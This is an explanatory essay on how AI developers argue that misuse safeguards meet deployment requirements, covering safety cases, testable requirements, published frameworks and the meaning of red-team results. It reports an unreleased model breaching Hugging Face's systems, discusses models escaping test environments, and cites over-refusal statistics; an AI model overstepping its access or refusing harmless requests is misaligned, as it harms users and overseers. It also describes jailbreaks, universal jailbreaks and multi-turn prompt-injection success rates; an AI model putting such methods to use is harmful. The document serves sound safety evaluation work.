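# Showing that safety evidence meets a deployment safeguard requirement, and stating the confidence

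## What has to be shown before deployment, and to whom

Developers of the most capable AI models set up safeguards: they train models to refuse harmful requests, screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, ban accounts, and limit who gets access. A safeguard requirement specifies what these measures must prevent, whom they must stop, and under what conditions, before the developer may deploy the model. A developer that says its evidence shows the requirement is met makes a sufficiency claim, and should also say how confident it is in that claim. Confidence means how strongly the evidence and argument support the claim, not how much risk the claim describes. A developer can be nearly certain that a moderate risk remains, or have only weak evidence that the risk is tiny.

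A developer needs such a claim when a model approaches the capability thresholds in the developer's safety framework. Several large developers have published these frameworks, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as company-wide policies for managing the risks of all their most advanced systems. The thresholds are levels of dangerous capability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. Little depends on whether the safeguards hold while a model is well below the thresholds, but they become "load bearing" when it gets close to them, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) puts it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that its next model might well require the stricter protections it calls ASL-3, and in 2025 it activated them for a new release.

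Suppose a company has an AI assistant that anyone will be able to use online. Its staff want to know whether the model could help a novice, someone with no specialist training and few resources, to carry out a large-scale attack. Suppose also that the company's threshold is six of ten planning stages, and that with the safeguards switched off, the model gets volunteers through seven stages in one round of tests and five in another. The company cannot tell from these results whether its model meets the threshold. Buhl and colleagues start from the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. If a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, deployment therefore depends on the safeguards, just as it would if the developer had confirmed the capability.

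### Too weak to cause the harm, or capable but contained

If the model had scored lower on the tests, the company could have argued that it is too weak to cause the harm. Researchers call this an inability argument, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the simplest and best understood argument available. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains the steps. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, works out how a user could cause a catastrophe with an unrestricted model. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are easier to test, such that a model unable to do them could not carry out the red team's strategies either. The argument requires that the model still fail these tasks after engineers train it further on them. The developer also has to defend three assumptions: that the extra training brings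 out whatever ability the model has, that the model will stay incapable as people modify it after release, and that the red team thinks up strategies about as well as real attackers would.

If the model can do the tasks, or the tests are inconclusive, the company has to argue that its safeguards hold. Clymer and colleagues classify most such arguments as control arguments, which claim that the system cannot cause the harm given the measures around it. The company describes the restrictions and then shows that users cannot evade them, assuming that some users will try the best strategy available. Refusal training fits awkwardly in this category because it changes the model's own behavior. Clymer and colleagues put resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse, under trustworthiness instead. An argument for a real assistant would have to combine control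 and trustworthiness.

This safeguards argument is the harder one to support, mainly because the testers lose their advantage. In an inability test, the developer can favor the attacker by removing the model's restrictions and training it on the tasks. If the model still fails, a novice using it will very probably fail too. In a safeguards test, the red team has a limited budget and a deadline, and Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than users collectively will after release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant's developer pays 20 testers for 200 hours each, or 4,000 hours in all. If the assistant attracts 50 million users and one in 10,000 of them spends two hours trying to break it, the attackers will have spent 10,000 hours. Most of those users are less skilled than a professional tester, so the developer needs an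 argument about skill as well as a count of hours.

The evidence is also largely negative, meaning that people looked for a way past the safeguards and did not find one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable models, says in *Safety cases at AISI* that such evidence can be trusted only alongside a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the red team had both the ability and the incentive to succeed. If contractors on a flat fee give up after a week, their failure is very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

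Safeguards can also become outdated faster than an inability argument, because somebody may publish a new jailbreak the day after launch. A developer arguing inability can build in a margin. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and in scaffolding, which is software built around a model to extend what it can do. The developer must replace the case once progress uses up the margin.

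And the methods are young. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that jailbreaks had so far got round refusal training easily, that nobody had well-established ways of supporting any argument beyond inability, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers came to rely on one. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* describes developers relying more and more on safeguards with no agreed way of judging whether they work. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.)

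Inability arguments also have problems, including the choice of threshold, and they stop holding as models improve. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that capability tests were enough for risks such as irreversible loss of control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. A year later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 to address misuse, a different risk for which safeguards had already begun to matter. A developer might also point to defenses outside the model, such as hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattack, an example given in the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. For the invented assistant, this would help only if the hardening were in place before release.

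### The safety case

Either argument is usually made as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

For the assistant, the objective is the safeguard requirement, say that the safeguards must prevent novices from getting help that would materially advance a large-scale attack. The sufficiency claim is that they do. Goemans and colleagues use "claim" for any statement about the state of the world, and they note that claims near the top of a case tend to be too vague to prove directly. Arguments connect them to narrower claims that somebody can check, often by one of two moves:

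- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Novices cannot get the help by asking plainly, they cannot get it with tricks already in circulation, and the company bans them before they can work out tricks of their own. This holds only if there is no other route, so the developer has to state that as a further claim and defend it.
- Substitution swaps a claim for one that is easier to test. "Novices cannot get past the safeguards" becomes "our red team could not get past the safeguards", which is a fair swap only if the red team is at least as good at it as the novices.

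Evidence consists of the observable facts that the claims ultimately rest on, such as the red team's logs or the classifier's error rates. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. For example, every tester may have written in English when the assistant answers in forty languages.

The scope limits the argument to the public chat product, with the classifier running, for the next six months. GovAI recommends that developers report on safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, since the same model may have different protections on different platforms. If the company also sells the assistant to businesses with the classifier turned off, it needs a separate argument for that deployment.

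Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case be about outcomes. The statement "We tested with the best available methods" describes a process and doesn't establish whether the assistant is safe. They also want the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion.

Safety cases come from older and more dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in British nuclear power. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, a plant needs a licence to operate, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002). Other industries followed, often after a disaster. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and the accident at Seveso in Italy came two years later. By 1984 British regulations required manufacturers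 with major hazards on site to write a safety report. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases only after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. In aviation, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010) covers the production of safety cases by aerodrome operators and air traffic services.

Under the older approach, safety meant following specific design rules. Under a safety case regime, whoever creates the risk has to analyze it. Wilkinson lists several common features of these regimes, including an independent regulator that is competent to challenge the analysis and able to prohibit the activity. Operators must also be frank about what they do not know. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's nuclear regulator gives its inspectors, tells them to expect a case to identify its weaknesses and areas of significant uncertainty.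 This approach has an appeal for AI, where detailed rules would soon be out of date and developers know more about their systems than any regulator does.

It is unclear how much of the older industries' record with safety cases carries over to AI. Buhl and colleagues concede that even in those industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do, and critics complain of false assurance. Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have adapted the idea. They argue that most AI safety cases cover only the point of deployment, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not only because it passed its flight tests. They add that if AI developers adopt the name without the methods, the success of safety cases elsewhere is no reason to use them for AI. The criticism applies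 to the invented company, which chose the training data that gave its model dangerous knowledge before it tested its classifier. An argument that begins at the release decision does not examine that choice.

### Five steps to a decision

For safeguards in particular, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) set out a process from the requirement to the decision. Here is that process applied to the assistant.

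1. State the safeguard requirements. The company's usage policy forbids users to plan attacks with the assistant. That is a rule for users, so the company rewrites it as a demand on the safeguards: they must prevent novices from getting such help. It also names the people it has in mind and the assumptions it makes about them.
2. Establish a safeguards plan. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful behavior out of the model, from access safeguards, which keep them off the system, and from maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective over time. For the assistant these might be refusal training and a classifier, account bans, and a standing team that collects new jailbreaks.
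3. Document the evidence of sufficiency. The company has a red team attack the safeguards, separately and all together, runs them against existing sets of harmful prompts, and tries automated attacks. The Institute wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the company gathered.
4. Establish a plan for regular assessment, because safeguards that hold at launch may not hold later.
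5. Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The company writes down why the safeguards meet the requirement and why they will go on meeting it.

Writing the requirement before running the tests helps prevent a company from choosing a requirement that its results happen to satisfy. The process does not cover theft of the model, and a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifier or account bans. It also does not specify how good the results in step three must be for the answer in step five to be yes. The AI Security Institute later asked which measurements to use and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

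### Who has to be convinced

The same claim goes to several audiences, who see different amounts of the evidence and can do different things about it.

Someone inside the company has to approve or refuse deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages of OpenAI's framework that describe its process. Staff compile a Safeguards Report covering how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of the organization write, review and stress-test a safety case. The engineers who built the assistant's classifier know it best, but they are also the people who would least want to find that it fails.

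Outside testers may attack the safeguards or review the developer's evidence. The AI Security Institute has tested safeguards on models including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both before and after release. It accepts that some details of a safeguard are commercially sensitive and that not every party needs all of them. The assistant's developer has to decide how much to tell testers, because a tester who does not know how the classifier works may miss weaknesses that a patient attacker would find.

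Buhl and colleagues report that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator has to approve the safety case before it grants a licence. For AI, they also describe weaker arrangements. A government could require developers to submit safety cases without having the power to block a release, or it could read the cases afterwards to judge whether a developer was negligent. Wilkinson argues that operators prepare a case rigorously when they know that a competent regulator will challenge it and has legal powers to act, even if the regulator seldom uses them.

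The public is the last audience and sees the least evidence. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers publish their justification, with redactions where necessary. Someone who reads that the red team failed to break the assistant, but can't read what the team tried or for how long, has weaker grounds for believing the claim than the company's board has.

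## Writing a requirement that evidence can meet or fail

The invented company turned a usage-policy ban into a requirement on its safeguards, but a requirement such as "Our safeguards must prevent malicious cyberattacks" is still hard to test. A student who gets the model to explain a published software flaw has arguably had help with an attack, and a foreign intelligence service with a thousand engineers will probably get something useful out of any model. Every developer would fail if either case counted, and a company that excludes both still has to decide which users count.

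*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out the AI Security Institute's five-step process, argues that clear problem statements have driven progress in many parts of machine learning and could do the same for safeguards. A clear safeguard requirement specifies the attacker, the attacker's resources and access, the outcome to prevent, the period it covers, the assumptions, how much risk may remain, and how confident the developer must be before deploying.

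### A ban on cyberattacks, rewritten

The Institute includes malicious cyberattacks among its examples. The company with the invented assistant might rewrite its ban as follows (the figures are also invented).

| Field | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Actor | Up to five people working together who can write ordinary software but have never built a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) |
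| Resources | $10,000, three months, and any jailbreak already in public circulation |
| Access | Paid accounts on the public chat product, including new accounts opened after a ban; no copy of the model and no special access for vetted users |
| Prohibited outcome | With the model's help, the team shuts down the network of a hospital or water utility, which it could not have done with the tools available on January 1, 2026 |
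| Period | Six months from release, or until the company changes the model or its classifier |
| Assumptions | The classifier screens all traffic; nobody steals the model; no more than 50 such teams try in the six months |
| Risk threshold | On average, fewer than 0.5 successful attacks over the period, which means that fewer than one team in 100 may succeed |
| Required confidence | Test results that rule out a higher success rate at the 95% level, and a written defense of each assumption |

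The first two fields determine whom the company has to hire as testers. Professional hackers would be a harder test than the requirement demands. If they fail, that is evidence that amateurs would too, but if they succeed, the company still doesn't know whether amateurs would. The access field matters because a company that forgets attackers can open new accounts will treat every ban as the end of the attack.

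Defining the prohibited outcome probably takes the most work. Forbidding "harmful answers" and counting them would be easier, but the count wouldn't measure how much the model helps an attacker, because a model can give a hundred unpleasant answers that are no use to one, or supply the one missing step in a single reply. Since testers can't shut down a real hospital, the company builds a replica network, counts successes there, and must then argue that the replica is realistic.

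The requirement also goes out of date. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for regular updates to cyber threat models, which describe who might attack and how, as new methods appear and the balance between attackers and defenders shifts.

The last two fields require more testing than the company might expect. Suppose the true success rate were one team in 100. The chance that *n* independent test teams would all fail is 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5% only at 299 teams. The company would therefore need 299 teams to work for three months each without one success, which is too expensive to be practical. If it hired 29 teams instead, it would see no successes about three times in four even with a true rate of one in 100. A clean result from 29 teams would rule out a rate of one in ten by the same 5% standard, but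 a rate just below that would still mean about five successful attacks from 50 attackers.

The company has learned this before running any tests. It can look for cheaper evidence, for instance by testing only whether teams get past the classifier, and then use the results to argue about the full attack. It can restrict access so that fewer teams try. Or it can tell whoever approves the release that it will never reach 95% by testing alone. If it quietly raises the threshold to one in ten because that is what the budget covers, it is basing the requirement on what it can afford to test.

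The company should also write down in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so an inconclusive result means that the company has not met the requirement.

### The standards developers have set themselves

No large developer has published a standard with all these fields filled in. The closest is probably one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that the company has since replaced. In that policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks below acceptable levels. For a model that needed the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had to show that it was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. One supporting criterion required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources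 were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe beyond what other available tools allowed.

The safeguards would fail this criterion if a red team on a realistic budget found a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of getting the model to answer most harmful questions, and repeatedly used it to extract detailed weapons instructions. One leaked answer would not be enough, because the criterion includes the word "consistently". "Highly unlikely" describes the risk, but the criterion doesn't specify how confident the developer must be that the risk is that low.

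Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard for the industry is a "strong argument". The first threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A developer with such a model should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use its products or steal the model.

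Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. It commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen its models' inputs and outputs. At the next threshold, a model could stand in for world-leading weapons specialists on a well-funded team. The recommendation to the industry then rises to safeguards that such a team would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. Anthropic's own plan is still to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but to apply them to more kinds of use. Anthropic does not state, as it does for the first threshold, that it expects to meet the industry standard.

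Anthropic would now plainly break its plan if it weakened its classifiers below the original version. A reliable, lasting jailbreak would undermine the strong argument, but the policy does not specify a result that would automatically defeat it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision, and they have no numerical confidence level to apply. Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and it suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects more bluntly that everything depends on trust, because the standard is flexible and the company can change the document at any time.

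The flexible standard has some merit. Anthropic adopted it on the grounds that nobody can yet specify which tests will matter for future models, and a list of controls written today may be wrong in a year. But a standard that can accommodate any future evidence may still count as met when that evidence is unfavorable.

OpenAI's standard has a similar gap. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be. A model fails when OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group, decides that too much risk remains. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*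 (2025), OpenAI described the update as having stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but complained that it falls short of a real commitment because its safeguard sections hardly mention the level of assurance.

Which risks a requirement covers matters as much as how it is worded. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A model would therefore not fail this standard, however badly its safeguards performed against propagandists.

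OpenAI has announced that it will change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the change a rewrite, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the document. OpenAI gave two reasons in August: an unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Both reasons concern danger inside the company before any customer has access, which a standard focused on deployment covers poorly. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company said it was still building towards full safety cases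 and that a framework to codify the practices was in progress.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the beginning of December 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework it published in May (OpenAI, 2026) explains how its practices fit new laws and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so it is not a replacement. In December, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported OpenAI's proposal that developers show "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way of setting the thresholds. Perplexity may help to show when a developer needs better safeguards, but it can't show whether the safeguards are good enough.

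Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, requires a safety case for any model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. The case has to show that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and general release can go ahead only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. That body's decision therefore determines whether the case passes or fails. The framework gives neither a confidence level nor a test result that would oblige the body to refuse, so two careful committees could read the same red-team report and disagree. But somebody has to write the argument down, so it is possible to find out later what the committee believed.

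### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires each developer to set its own level of acceptable risk, in a particular form.

A developer must define measurable tiers for each serious risk it identifies. It must base them on what the model can do, though it may add the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that there is still a tier to measure against as the model becomes dangerous. For some less standard risks, other criteria may replace the tiers. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and why that method works. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it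 must not go ahead.

It must also leave a safety margin. The Code lists three sources of error for the margin to cover. The risk may grow, for example because the model gains abilities after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. The safeguards may also work less well than expected once people try to get around them.

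The invented company's capability tests, with scores of seven and five against a threshold of six, show how a margin helps. If the company had decided beforehand to lower the threshold by one stage for weak testing and another for improvements after release, it would act at four, and both scores would be above that. A safeguard requirement can include a margin too. If the company can accept at most one team in 100, it might require evidence for at most one in 200, to allow for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

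The Code requires an appropriate margin but does not specify its size. Two companies could therefore both comply with very different amounts of room for error, at least until a regulator or auditor objects. But a company that writes down a measurable tier and a margin has set a requirement that a result can fail to meet, which it would not have done by writing only "acceptable".

### Dangerous compared with what?

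A safeguard requirement can be absolute or marginal. An absolute requirement limits the risk that remains after the safeguards, regardless of what help attackers can get elsewhere. A marginal requirement limits what the model adds to the help attackers can already get from search engines, published tools or a rival's model. The cyber requirement is marginal because it compares the model's help with the tools available on a fixed date.

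Comparing a model with a baseline is hard to avoid, because a developer prevents nothing by withholding instructions that are also in a library book. But if the baseline moves with each release, the risk can keep growing. If each new model is allowed to raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by up to 10% over whatever is already on the market, the chance could rise by 77% after six releases, even though every release met its requirement. A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where it compares the model with, for example, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

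Comparison with rivals can also hide risk that companies create together. Suppose two companies sell models with equally poor safeguards. If one withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, even though together they are responsible for all of it.

Anthropic nevertheless moved towards comparison with other developers in 2026. Its earlier policy aimed to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The company now argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened.

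The policy makes the argument somewhat harder to use. Anthropic has to report the absolute risk remaining for each threat, and to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If it relies on comparison in a high-risk market, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, have to approve it. If Anthropic has a clear lead on highly capable models, it commits to delaying until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes the lead is significant.

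The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. That condition is hard to satisfy honestly. Weaker safeguards add no risk only if nearly every attacker who benefits could have got the same help from the rival, and a developer usually can't see enough of a competitor's safeguards to know. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether its own competitor clauses apply.

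It seems better to set the requirement as an absolute figure and treat comparison with rival models as a separate argument for releasing a model that misses it. People exposed to an attack care how likely it is, and it is little comfort to them that a competitor's model would have helped the attacker anyway. If a company releases a model only because its rivals' models are worse, it should say that its own model failed the absolute requirement.

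### Numbers and words

The best argument for putting a number in a requirement is that it lets a company work out how much evidence it needs. The invented company found out that it needed 299 teams only because it had written "one in 100". If it had written "very unlikely", it might have hired ten teams, seen no successes and declared the requirement met.

Numbers can also give a false sense of precision. The company's figure of 50 attacking teams is a guess, and if 500 teams try, a success rate of one in 100 means an average of five successful attacks instead of 0.5. A numerical threshold can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The original wording didn't make clear whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress. If AI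 normally improves ninefold in a year by some measure, twice the progress means two years' worth in one, or 81-fold. In July, Anthropic had to clarify that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace flat. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into measurable terms.

Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold safety buffer, which looked rigorous although nobody knew how to measure it. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that one set of evaluations had not been designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The new version of the policy dropped the figure after a year.

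A requirement without numbers can still be one that evidence can meet or fail. For example, one of Anthropic's goals for highly capable models is that its own red team should become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. If the outsiders keep finding serious jailbreaks that the staff missed, Anthropic has not reached that goal. A developer writing a safeguard requirement should use numbers where it can measure them, and elsewhere use words specific enough that it can describe a result that would show the requirement was not met.

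### How requirements go wrong

A developer can check for an empty requirement by writing the worst red-team report it can imagine and seeing whether the model would fail. For example, if the requirement is "We will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk," the report might describe an amateur who broke the classifier on the first afternoon. The developer could still reply that the attack took unusual creativity, that account bans would have caught the amateur eventually, and that its safeguards were appropriate all along. If even the worst report can't show that the model fails the requirement, a good report doesn't provide much reassurance.

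Sometimes a developer starts with a requirement that the evidence could fail to meet, then edits it once the evidence comes in. Such an edit is hard to judge from outside because it may be reasonable. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of the model, originally excluded from its scope only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3 for a new model, the company also excluded other sophisticated insiders. It explained that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. That may well be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if the company had made it a year earlier.

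The same log contains a milder case from 2024, in which Anthropic had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with others that it considered a stronger test, without first updating the policy. Anthropic disclosed this itself and now records each revision in a changelog. Its *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the thresholds that changed since the previous report. Readers can see from a changelog that a requirement changed, but to learn whether the change mattered, they need the developer to judge the same results under both the old and new wording and explain any difference in the verdict.

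Developers also list measures in requirements that should specify outcomes. A company could fully keep a promise to "run a classifier, ban abusive accounts and pay for red-teaming" even if amateurs could easily get past its safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced many specific ASL-3 controls with the overall standard they had to achieve. Its present commitment to ASL-3-strength protections partly reverses that change.

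Compliance with a list of measures can be easy to check without showing that a model is contained. In its new rules for monitoring its models in training, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An auditor could check compliance from the logs in a morning. But a model that breaks out of its test environment might do its damage in the first five minutes, or never trigger an alert. The 30-minute rule is worth including in the safeguards plan as one measure, under a requirement that limits how often a model may get out and what it may reach if it does.

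## What test results show about safeguards

The company with the invented assistant has its requirement and, a few weeks later, a set of results. A test of 3,000 harmful prompts produced no failures. The red team found no successful attack, a bug bounty paid out for a few minor leaks, and an automated attack ran all weekend without success. An outside laboratory found nothing serious, and two network-security specialists think the leaked answers are harmless. The requirement is that fewer than one attacking team in 100 succeeds, and none of these results measures that directly. Before the company can use them to argue for a level of risk, it has to work out the narrower claim that each one supports.

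### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a list of harmful requests, many of them wrapped in known jailbreaks. The developer runs them against the model and grades the responses. The test costs little and the developer can rerun it at will, so it is a good way to compare two versions of a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports such a test of classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block help with chemical weapons. The test set held 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. That is good evidence that the classifiers stop most attacks of the kinds the researchers could think of.

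A developer can also get a high refusal rate with a model that refuses nearly everything. On *RefusalBench*, a set of biology prompts, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but they also refuse anywhere from 3% to 91% of harmless ones. A company that launched the model that refuses 91% of harmless requests would soon be under pressure to loosen it, and once it did, the test result would no longer apply.

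In a November 13, 2026 paper on safety evaluations, Anthropic criticized refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on refusals but fails the person in crisis, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details. It therefore recommends measuring both needless refusals and harmful answers.

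The paper also objects to tests that consist of a single prompt. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a conversation in which each question looks harmless but the questions together reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point. Scores under this rule are not comparable with single-prompt scores. If a model responds badly to 1% of messages, independently, about 10% of ten-message conversations will contain a bad response.

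The measured gaps can be much larger. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could react to the answers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single prompts and 24.7% of the time in conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so a developer can't use a standard multiplier to convert a single-prompt score into a conversation score. Cisco ran 1,456 conversations, an average of under 100 per model, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be chance.

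### No failures in 3,000 trials

The calculation showing that the company needed 299 test teams has a shortcut. If the safeguard fails independently in each trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim, at the 95% confidence level, that the failure probability is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

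But suppose the company's 3,000 prompts are 100 variants each of 30 templates. If the safeguard stops one variant of a template, it will probably stop the other 99, so the company may have run the equivalent of only 30 independent tests. In the worst case, the bound is 3/30, or roughly 10%.

For the cases in between, a common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even with ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as only about 275 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

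A clean result gives the company no way to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to examine for a pattern. For a rough guide, the company could rerun the prompts with the classifier turned off and check whether the successful attacks come mostly from a few templates.

Real test sets have this structure too. All the held-out attempts in Sharma and colleagues' test aim at the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers calculated their error bars with a formula that treats attempts as independent, so the error bars are probably too narrow for predicting how the classifiers would do on a new question.

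A bigger problem with using 3/*n* for safeguards is that it assumes the trials are a random sample of what will happen later. That is reasonable for light bulbs, but not for attackers, who build on attempts that nearly worked and tell each other what succeeded.

Suppose that 0.1% of the prompts in a large collection defeat the safeguard. An attacker who tries 2,000 of them at random will find at least one that works about 86% of the time. He can then reuse it and post it online for others. The success rate of attackers may therefore be close to 100%, even though only 0.1% of the prompts work. A skilled attacker would need far fewer than 2,000 tries, because he wouldn't choose at random.

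The company can use the 3/*n* bound for people who ask plainly or paste in an old jailbreak, if its test prompts resemble the ones those people use. For determined attackers, it needs results from testers who also searched for ways around the safeguards.

### Thousands of hours against one family of classifiers

Red-team exercises and bug bounties show whether people with certain skills, information and incentives got past the safeguards in a certain number of hours. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have one of the fullest public records of such tests.

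For the first exercise, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part over two months. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours. The task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

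The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. He had a point, since nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the researchers think that many of the higher scores came from weaknesses in the grading rather than from useful answers. A developer that reports "no universal jailbreak" should publish the full distribution of scores, as Sharma and colleagues did.

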